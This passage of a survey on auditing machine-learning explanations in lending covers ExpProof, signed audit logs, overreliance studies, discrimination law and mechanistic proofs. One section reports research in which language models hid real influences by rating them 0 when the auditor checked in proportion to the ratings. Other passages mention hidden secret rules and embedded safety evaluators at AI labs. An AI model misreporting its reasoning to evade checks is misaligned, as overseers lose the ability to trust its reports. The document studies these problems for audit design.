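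A local explanation must pass the test to be trusted, but passing is not sufficient. The explanation "We approve everyone with one open line" has a local loss of zero, yet it leaves out the lender's use of postcodes.

An auditor who can submit invented cases is in a better position, because she can test many cases even in a tiny region. If 300 random cases in a region all match the rule, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the rule is wrong for less than 1 per cent of cases drawn the same way. That bound may not hold for real applicants, who may differ from the cases she invented.

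### Proving that the lender followed the method

A lender can prove some things about an explanation without revealing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for LIME explanations.

The lender first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but ties the lender to them, because the lender can't find other weights that match it. The lender also commits to the settings of the explanation method or makes them public. When an applicant submits her data, she receives a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets her check, without learning the weights, that the lender followed the stated procedure.

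The proof covers each step of the calculation:

1. LIME needs random cases near the applicant's. The software generates them from two random numbers, one that the lender committed to in advance and one that the applicant supplies, so neither side can pick convenient cases.
2. The committed model must have produced the predictions for those cases.
3. The cases must have the correct weights, with nearby ones counting for more if the chosen version of LIME requires it.
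4. LIME's simple stand-in model must fit those predictions almost as well as possible. The proof checks the quality of the fit instead of repeating the search for the best one, which saves a lot of computing.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. For small neural networks and standard LIME, the lender's computer took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the applicant's took about 0.12 seconds to check it. LIME can be uninformative when every nearby case gets the same decision, so they also tried a version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision, which took nearly five minutes per proof. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees, so these times are a poor guide to how long the system would take on a large commercial model.

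The commitment addresses a weakness in the earlier XAudit results, which assumed that the company answered truthfully. A lender can no longer explain one model while deciding with another, as long as applicants compare the proved prediction with the decision they receive. Committing to a baseline would also be useful, although ExpProof doesn't cover SHAP. A lender that had committed to the nine cases as its baseline couldn't switch to a reference applicant to get a more convenient chart.

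But the lender could produce a valid proof for either baseline, because the proof shows only that the lender followed the procedure, not that the procedure was a good one. Yadav and colleagues also say that their system can't detect a model that its owner trained to give harmless-looking explanations alongside biased predictions. They suggest adding proofs about the training process, which other researchers have begun to develop. Applicants would still need separate evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful and stable.

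### Signed audit records

Proofs like these concern the calculation, but an auditor may also need to know that nobody has rewritten the records since the decision. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a lender sign a packet of evidence for every decision. The packet contains the applicant's data, the prediction, attributions, a counterfactual explanation and the version of the lender's policy. The software combines short digital fingerprints of the packets into a tree, so changing an old packet would change the fingerprint at the top. To check that one of 10,000 packets belongs to the log, an auditor needs only about three other fingerprints. Their prototype could produce about 4,120 packets a second, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

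Each packet also refers to a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The lender publishes this graph before using the model and marks the paths along which a protected characteristic, such as sex, is allowed to influence the decision. The software then calculates how many decisions would change if the characteristic acted only through the forbidden paths.

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the idea on 10,000 artificial loan applicants. In one version, they made the outcome depend directly on sex. With the correct graph, the measured harm was 0.430, far above their limit of 0.05. When they left the direct path from sex to the outcome out of the graph, the measured harm fell to 0.012, the same as for data with no added discrimination. They present this as a warning about modelling mistakes, but a lender that draws its own graph could also benefit from leaving out such a path,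 and every signature would still be valid.

The design assumes the issuer is honest. An auditor can therefore use a signed log to confirm what the lender recorded and that the record hasn't changed since, which would help in a dispute over what an applicant was told. The auditor still has to test the model or have outside experts review the graph to establish that the record was true when the lender signed it.

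### Checks that don't depend on the report

If an auditor with a limited budget starts with the inputs that the provider reports as most important, the audit can reward under-reporting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models to answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. To check a rating, they replaced the rated part three times and recorded how often the answer changed.

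The model lost points according to the squared difference between its rating $p$ and the measured influence. If the true influence is $\Delta$ and the auditor makes $n$ replacements, the expected loss from one check is

$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The second term is the penalty from measurement noise, which applies even to a truthful report. Suppose replacing a part of the question changes the answer half the time. If the auditor tests three replacements, a truthful rating of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of about 0.08 per check, while a rating of 0 incurs about 0.33. But if the auditor checks parts in proportion to their ratings, a part rated 0 is never checked and incurs no penalty. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on what the model reports, the truthful rating has the lower average penalty.

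Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent whose only objective was its score. They used 4,000 sets of results from five language models on four standard question sets covering social bias, arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge.

| How the auditor chooses what to check | Truthful ratings | Real influences rated 0 | Exaggerated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
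| In proportion to the reported ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion to the ratings, with a bonus for reporting an influence | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The auditor can still use the report to guide its checks. Reserving 10 per cent of the budget for checks made regardless of the ratings brought the share of truthful ratings back to about 98 per cent, without increasing the total number of checks. Two other standard scoring rules gave similar results.

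When shown the expected reward for each option, real language models almost always chose to hide influences under the proportional rule and to report truthfully under the fixed one. They adapted much less when given only a description of the rule. In repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence.

The proportional rule can miss a feature that affects the model's answer, because an auditor who follows the ratings won't test a feature rated 0. In one question, a man did well in a maths interview and a woman did badly, and the model had to say who was good at maths. It named the man and rated gender 0, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the genders. This doesn't establish bias, since altering the genders may also have changed the correct answer.

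The argument about incentives applies to a lender as well as a language model, if the lender expects trouble from each input an auditor examines. The lender can use the nine-case baseline to report a postcode contribution of 0, and an auditor who follows the report will then test only the credit lines.

A 10 per cent reserve may be too small for a single audit, however. With 100 checks and 20 inputs, the reserve is ten checks, or an average of half a check per input. That may be enough to discourage under-reporting when audits are frequent and penalties are reliable, but a single audit could easily miss a postcode effect. Zhang and colleagues let the auditor assign more of the reserve to inputs known to be sensitive, which in lending would include postcodes.

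### Query access, full access and embedded assessors

With query access, an auditor can test a counterfactual explanation, repeat a SHAP calculation for a small model, or change the postcode in an application to see whether the result changes. Query access doesn't show that the system answering the queries is the one that makes the real decisions. The auditor can look for a mismatch by submitting past applications and comparing the answers with the lender's records.

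An auditor with full access to the model, code and data can check much more. She can compute SHAP values with her own baseline, run a solver to find formal explanations, and retrain the model to see whether its ranking of inputs is stable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think some access of this kind is the only way forward for complex models, though they don't specify exactly what an auditor would need. The files may still not show which baselines the lender tried and rejected, or whether staff use a different version of the model for some customers.

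An embedded assessor works inside the company and can follow up such questions with the people involved. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case for AI safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that examining only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development or depend on the company's own procedures.

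Two AI companies published terms for such assessors in autumn 2026. The assessors examine the safety of advanced AI models, not lenders' explanations of credit decisions, but the terms show what a company may let an outsider see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the conditions in detail and includes a comparison with the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

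OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access differs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Apollo project's terms in more detail.

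| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
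| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
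| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily.

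The rule on staff conversations could greatly affect an audit of explanations. Suppose an employee tells an assessor that the lender tried five baselines and kept the one that gave postcodes the smallest contribution. Under terms like Apollo's, the assessor could publish this only if the lender confirmed it or she found other evidence, such as the discarded charts. If the lender refused to confirm it, she could report the refusal and explain how it limited her conclusions.

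Both arrangements are voluntary, whereas supervisors under the AI Act have legal powers to demand documents and data. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work. A lender that invited an assessor would have to negotiate these points itself, so an auditor relying on the assessor's report would also need to read the agreement.

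## What people conclude when they are shown an explanation

People may draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even if an auditor has confirmed that it is correct. For example, they may take a SHAP value of 0 for the postcode to mean that the model ignores postcodes. Researchers study how people interpret explanations by showing them one and asking whether they would follow the model, deploy it or call it fair. Much of this work concerns overreliance, which means accepting a model or its output when the evidence doesn't warrant it.

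### Accurate details about a biased model

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested whether accurate but irrelevant details make people trust a bad model. The model predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass, and it uses no other information. Because most candidates in the data passed, it was right in 93.7 per cent of cases. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right in 94.8 per cent.

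They recruited 83 people online and randomly gave each one of three explanations:

- The shortest contained the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
- The second added statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The third also added charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates, with their real exam results.

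Each person judged eight candidates. Those who saw the longest explanation agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups combined. Their rate of wrongful agreement was also higher, at 89.3 per cent compared with 75.3 per cent. They reported more trust in the model than people who saw the shortest explanation.

People shown the shortest explanation were the most likely to notice the bias, with 12 of 28 mentioning a problem with race or gender in written comments. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the model was using, and nobody identified it fully.

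The participants were a small sample of lay people. The results on fairness are weaker than those on agreement. Of four ratings of the model's fairness, only the one about race differed significantly between the groups. It averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the group shown the shortest explanation and 4.8 in each of the other groups.

Participants in the experiment saw no feature attributions, so it isn't direct evidence against SHAP. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out importance scores, which would have exposed the model because exact SHAP values of the usual marginal kind would have been zero for every input except race and gender. The result is more relevant to the material that accompanies a chart in an audit file. Like the name of the university, a statement that the method has a mathematical proof is accurate and impressive but irrelevant to whether the model treats Black men fairly.

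### Explanations that leave out the decisive input

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested what happens when an explanation omits the input that readers care about. They asked 47 law students which factors a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often rejected race and gender and wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not jail time or missed court dates.

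In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of its three explanations, each with a fidelity of at least 97 per cent. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail time and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
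| An explanation with jail time and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the 9.1 per cent is probably one person. Even so, the gap between 9.1 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. All the students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The warning didn't prevent the error, but the experiment can't show whether it helped, because no group went without it.

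The students applied a sensible rule, to reject a model that uses race or gender, but they wrongly assumed that a factor missing from the explanation was also missing from the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even perfect fidelity doesn't justify that assumption. A reader could make the same mistake with the credit model's formal explanation, "one open credit line".

An explanation that did name race and gender worked well, since only 10 per cent of the students who saw it would have deployed the model. The remaining six students from the first survey could explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the critics' advice that examiners ask their own questions.

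### Whether explanations improve decisions

Some overreliance might be tolerable if explanations made people's decisions better overall. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments, drawn from 27 articles, in which people chose between set options. The effect in each comparison is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the spread of individual results.

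| Comparison | Participants | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 |

An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with an explanation does better than about 54 per cent of people without one. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but the difference between types of explanation wasn't significant either.

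Accuracy can rise along with overreliance. Suppose a model is right in 80 per cent of cases, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy changes by

$$0.8\times 10-0.2\times 10=+6\ \text{percentage points}$$

but they also accept 10 percentage points more of the model's mistakes. A bank might be content with this. A supervisor who counts on loan officers to catch the mistakes should not be.

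*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate.

Studies of clinicians show similar harm from wrong advice, though they don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, either with no advice or with an AI recommendation and a brief justification. The two groups did about equally well on average, but clinicians given wrong recommendations did worse than those given no advice.

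Other evidence suggests that the recommendation itself influences people's decisions. Barot also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the quality of the advice affected doctors' diagnoses, whether the doctors thought it came from an AI system or a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI suggested the wrong category, regardless of their experience.

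The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants automated systems to give operators a clear rationale, so they can judge whether the logic is sound. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the EDPS also warns that explainability "may even cause overreliance". The two positions are compatible if the rationale contains something the operator can check.

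### Explanations designed to reveal bias

An explanation might help more if it showed the model's bias directly. Daish and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole to candidates based on US criminal records. The researchers had altered the records so that each race and sex had the same criminal histories. Participants made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI was towards one racial group and which inputs contributed to the bias.

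For each participant, the researchers compared accuracy for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, and recorded the size of each gap but not its direction. The last row of the table shows the calculated average gap that chance would produce for someone who was right 60 per cent of the time for both groups, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy.

| | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI advice (16 decisions) | With advice and chart (32 decisions) |
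|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by race, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex, in percentage points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the decline in the measured gaps may have nothing to do with the charts. Participants made more decisions in each successive condition, and random gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. The researchers ran a simulation before the study and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results. However, the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they closely follow the pattern expected from chance.

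The charts also did little to reduce overreliance. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, which isn't a significant difference. The recommendations were simulated and right only half the time, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a system that is usually right. Participants rated the tool harder to use with the chart.

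*NoMatterXAI* (2024) provides more encouraging evidence. In its user study, online workers compared three text-classification models with measured bias levels of 17.1, 5.5 and 0.7 per cent. They saw explanations built from changes to a text that don't alter the model's decision, and these explanations helped them rank the models by bias. The workers had a definition of bias and a specific comparison to make, which is more guidance than a loan officer gets from a SHAP chart.

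Even careful readers can't find information that an explanation doesn't contain. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that detect hate speech in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They measured how much weight various explanation methods gave to words for a race, gender or religion, and how much the prediction changed when they replaced those words with words for another group. The best methods identified biased predictions well, but no method reliably picked out the fairest of several models.

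In this test, versions of a method that reported only the size of each word's contribution found bias better than versions that also reported its sign. Sizes without signs generally don't add up to the model's output, so the more useful version of a method such as Integrated Gradients did not satisfy completeness.

### Bank staff who saw a discriminatory weight

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how well a chosen job applicant did at simple sums or how much a chosen loan applicant repaid.

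About a third of the professionals got no AI advice, another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. Everyone with AI advice also saw plus and minus signs, based on LIME, for each of the applicant's characteristics. With the generic AI, a man might get two pluses for gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers had also told the generic AI group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

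The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men. The generic AI also increased discrimination against Italian applicants.

The law students, by contrast, refused to deploy a model once they saw that it used race and gender. The students had to judge the model, whereas the professionals had to pick an applicant and earned more if they picked well. A chart that lets an auditor spot discrimination may therefore do little to stop a loan officer from acting on it. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

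The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the explanations, because no group received AI advice without them. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a system's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to rely on it too much. If they are right, making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires of providers, would address only part of the problem. The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

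### Judges and counterfactual explanations

Judges can misread an explanation in a way that its designers never considered. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting US state judges while they decided whether to release invented defendants before trial. All eight already used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from nine factors, such as age and previous convictions. After each decision, the judge saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have changed the tool's recommendation, and could then revise the decision.

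All eight judges at first took these hypothetical changes for facts. One judge saw a version with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant's record had changed. Others couldn't understand how one defendant could have changes pointing towards both release and detention. After the researchers explained the mistake, the judges generally ignored the counterfactuals, because they had to decide about the real defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, including examples of how to use the information, but the result was the same.

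One judge did see a possible use for counterfactuals. If a single small change moved the recommendation a long way, the judge would want to know why the tool was so sensitive. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped judges would use counterfactuals this way, as evidence about the tool.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training explains the confusion. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone with a different past. The difficulty may be smaller for a judge who hears a challenge to a refused loan, which is a different task. Yacoby and colleagues note that many employment discrimination cases depend on whether the employer would have made the same decision about a person of another race or gender. The counterfactual "approved in band 0 instead of band 2" fits that kind of question well. A refusal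 letter should still make clear that the change is hypothetical, especially as the Court of Justice has come close to endorsing such explanations.

The study is small, with eight judges who each completed only about four cases. Its strengths are that practising judges used a tool they already knew, and that all eight made the same mistake.

### Auditors and supervisors

Research on financial auditors has dealt more with their attitude to advice than with explanations of models. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, varied how specific a specialist's explanation was and whether the specialist was a person or a computer system. When the explanation was less specific, auditors thought less about the evidence and showed signs of algorithm aversion. More detail might therefore help auditors use sound evidence,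 but Correll and colleagues' results suggest it could also make them accept a bad model. Gies Business (2026) describes two further experiments, which didn't vary the explanation but tested whether auditors accept AI-supported advice more readily after writing about their professional strengths.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closer to the task of reading an audit file. It gave four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce the records of earlier audits and asked what else they would need to know before acting on a finding. But the records contained attacks on AI systems rather than explanations of individual decisions.

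*Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) compared the views of Dutch banks and supervisory authorities. The two groups differed in how much they wanted explanations to cover. The paper recommends separating requirements for explaining the model from requirements for explaining the wider system in which a bank uses it. Knowing what supervisors want from an explanation doesn't show what they would conclude from a particular SHAP chart.

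### An experiment on the guarantee itself

None of these experiments varied whether readers were told that an explanation had a mathematical guarantee. The credit example could be used to test this. Such an experiment would need two lenders that produce the same explanation but treat postcodes differently. For example, the original lender and the one that gives every postcode band 0.2 have identical SHAP charts for the band 1 applicant with one open line, but only the original lender uses postcodes.

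The participants should be supervisors, auditors and judges. Each would read a file about the approved applicant from one of the lenders, in one of three versions chosen at random:

- the SHAP chart alone
- the chart, with a true statement that SHAP values are mathematically proven to account for the whole difference between the score and the baseline
- the chart and that statement, with a further sentence explaining that the proof doesn't show whether the model uses postcodes

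The researchers would ask participants whether the values add up, whether the lender uses postcodes, and whether the applicant would have received the same score in another band. Participants could answer "The file doesn't settle this", which would be correct for the last two questions. They would also have a small budget that they could keep or spend on querying the model.

If the statement about the proof made more people answer that the lender ignores postcodes, or made them buy fewer queries, the guarantee would be causing overreliance. If it only improved their answers about the arithmetic, it would be working as intended. The third version would test whether one sentence can correct a misreading, which is uncertain because the warning in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study failed. Another version could test whether people read too much into a proof about the decision itself, by replacing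 the chart with the formal explanation "one open credit line", which is also correct for both lenders.

The experiment would need more people than most of the earlier ones. It would need about 160 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 30 to 45 per cent. Groups of 28, as in the bar exam study, would give the same chance only if wrong answers rose from 30 to about 67 per cent. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited more than a thousand professionals through commercial survey panels, so recruiting enough auditors and bank staff should be possible. Supervisors and judges are scarcer, so each might have to read several files about different lenders.

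## Whether a guarantee can say anything about intent

"Intent" can mean an organisation's purpose, for instance whether a lender chose postcodes in order to exclude some neighbourhoods. Discrimination cases depend on this kind of intent. The word can also mean an aim that a trained model pursues although its developer did not choose it. AI safety researchers study this second kind, mostly in language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The nine-case credit model is too simple to have aims of its own, but a lender could ask a language model to review its decisions, and an auditor would then have to consider both kinds of intent.

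### The lender's purpose

Two lenders could use the same credit table, one because postcodes predict repayment and the other because it wants fewer customers from band 2, and every explanation of their decisions could be identical. If an auditor who has studied the table thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a lender using it wanted to exclude band 2, an exact SHAP chart computed from the same table gives her no reason to change that estimate.

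A zero attribution for a protected trait has the same weakness. Suppose the lender's records include ethnic origin, which the model ignores, and that one minority makes up the whole of band 2 and lives nowhere else. The applicant in band 2 with two open lines scores 0.1, which is 0.3 below the average of the nine cases. The two common versions of SHAP divide that shortfall differently:

| Version of SHAP | Postcode | Credit lines | Ethnic origin | Sum |
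|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Conditional | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Completeness holds in both rows. A lender that picked postcodes because they identify the minority would still get a zero for ethnic origin under the marginal version. The conditional version would give −0.1 even to a lender that had never thought about ethnic origin, because ethnic origin carries the same information as the postcode.

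How a lender chose its explanation may be better evidence of intent than the numbers in it. If a manager asked staff for whichever version gave ethnic origin a value of zero, that request would suggest the manager had something to hide.

### What discrimination law treats as evidence

US credit law has put more weight on purpose since July 2026, when the CFPB's amendment removed the effects test. The new official interpretation, as quoted by the consumer law organisation NCLC, covers neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic. The law firm Husch Blackwell explains that the CFPB reads the statute's phrase "on the basis of" as referring to the actor's intent. Courts may disagree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate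 Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects in employment and housing, but according to Financial Services Perspectives it has never decided whether the credit statute allows them. In the EU, a postcode rule can be indirect discrimination whatever the lender intended.

Someone who has to prove purpose normally starts with documents. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) says that a plaintiff without documentary evidence of a firm's preferences might need some kind of statistical demonstration. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) notes that courts also accept indirect evidence, because people may be unable or unwilling to explain their decisions honestly. In the lender's case, useful documents would include the minutes of the meeting that approved postcodes, results for the alternatives the team tried, and messages about the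 people who live in band 2. Some of this may be in the technical documentation, because Annex IV of the AI Act requires the reasons behind key design choices. But the lender writes that documentation for a supervisor, so messages from the time are likely to be more candid.

Purpose in this legal sense need not be hostile. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) describes a case in which the US Supreme Court found that a city had committed disparate treatment, the US term for intentional discrimination, by calling off a set of promotions. The city feared liability for their unequal effects but lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for that fear. The Court looked at why the city acted and what it knew at the time, neither of which an analysis of the promotion scores alone could have shown.

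### Formal properties offered as evidence of intent

Some machine-learning papers treat a formal property of a model as if it settled the legal question. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* reports that several papers claimed a system cannot commit disparate treatment if it doesn't explicitly use the protected trait to make a prediction. A SHAP value of zero for the trait could appear to support this claim.

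The paper's own analysis shows what is wrong with the claim. A network can infer a trait from other data, such as a photograph, and adjust its score accordingly:

$$\text{score}=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score from a model trained without regard to the trait, $g(x)$ is the network's estimate of the trait, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants. If $a_1$ isn't zero, two people with the same $f(x)$ can get different scores because the network places them in different groups, even though the trait isn't an input.

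*Conscientious Classification* (2019), by contrast, claims that one can "deduce disparate treatment" if changing only the protected trait changes the outcome. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* calls it "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable, because the legal question is motive and an algorithm has none. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* takes a middle position, that building a system to use the trait explicitly demonstrates intent, but that intent can also be shown in other ways. That seems right if the lender built the model. A lender that bought the model without knowing the supplier had left the trait among the inputs has a better defence.

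In Lakkaraju and Bastani's related bail experiment, law students misjudged whether the model used race, but that is not the same as misjudging anyone's purpose.

### Proofs that bound a model's performance

An auditor who suspects that a model has an aim of its own might hope for a proof based on its internal workings. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed proofs of this type, which guarantee a minimum average score. Let $M$ be the model, $t$ an input drawn from a stated distribution, $l$ the correct answer and $s$ a rule for scoring the model's output. The proof supplies a number $b$ such that

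$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(l,M(t))\bigr]\ge b$$

The proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any model of the same design, this number never exceeds the model's true average score. Running the calculation on the actual weights gives $b$.

Gross and colleagues tested the method on 151 very small networks that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They studied the weights of one network and found that the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower one, then copies the number it attends to. The other networks worked in much the same way. With this account, the researchers did not have to check all 16.8 million possible sequences. Wherever the account left part of the network unexplained, they assumed in the proof that this part had the worst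 possible effect.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into three paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of how the paths work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

In this method, an incorrect explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to test explanations from any source. The completeness property doesn't provide such a test for SHAP values.

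The guarantee still covers only the score and distribution someone specified. An accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent allows wrong answers on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the proof doesn't identify them. A network with a secret rule for a handful of sequences could easily meet the bound.

A proof could, however, limit harmful behaviour without settling what the model is aiming at. If the score is 0 when the model takes a forbidden action and 1 otherwise, then

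$$\Pr(\text{forbidden action})\le 1-b$$

With $b$ at 0.953, a model could still take an average of 47,000 forbidden actions per million decisions, so the bound would have to be far tighter. Someone would also have to define the forbidden action formally, which is possible for "approves a loan above the legal limit" but much harder for "misleads the auditor". Network size is another obstacle, since these networks had a single layer. Gross and colleagues warn that when small unexplained errors pass through several parts of a network, assuming the worst about each can make the bound useless.

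### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with named steps and look for those steps in the network's internal state. For a network trained to reproduce the lender's decisions, the algorithm might look up A for the postcode and B for the credit lines, add them, and compare the total with 0.45.

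To test this, a researcher runs the network on an applicant in band 0 with two open lines, whom the lender approves with a score of 0.5. She then runs it on an applicant in band 2 and copies the part of that run's internal state that supposedly holds A into the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now refuse the first applicant, because the total has fallen to 0.0 + 0.1. She repeats this for many pairs of applicants and records how often the algorithm predicts the result.

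A network may spread the value of A over many neurons. The researcher therefore converts the internal state $h$ into new coordinates with a reversible function $\varphi$, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back:

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\text{swap}[\varphi(h)]\bigr)$$

Most researchers allow only linear functions, which in effect rotate the coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that meets five conditions:

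- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Each layer of the network keeps different inputs distinguishable.
- In each layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs match the algorithm's.

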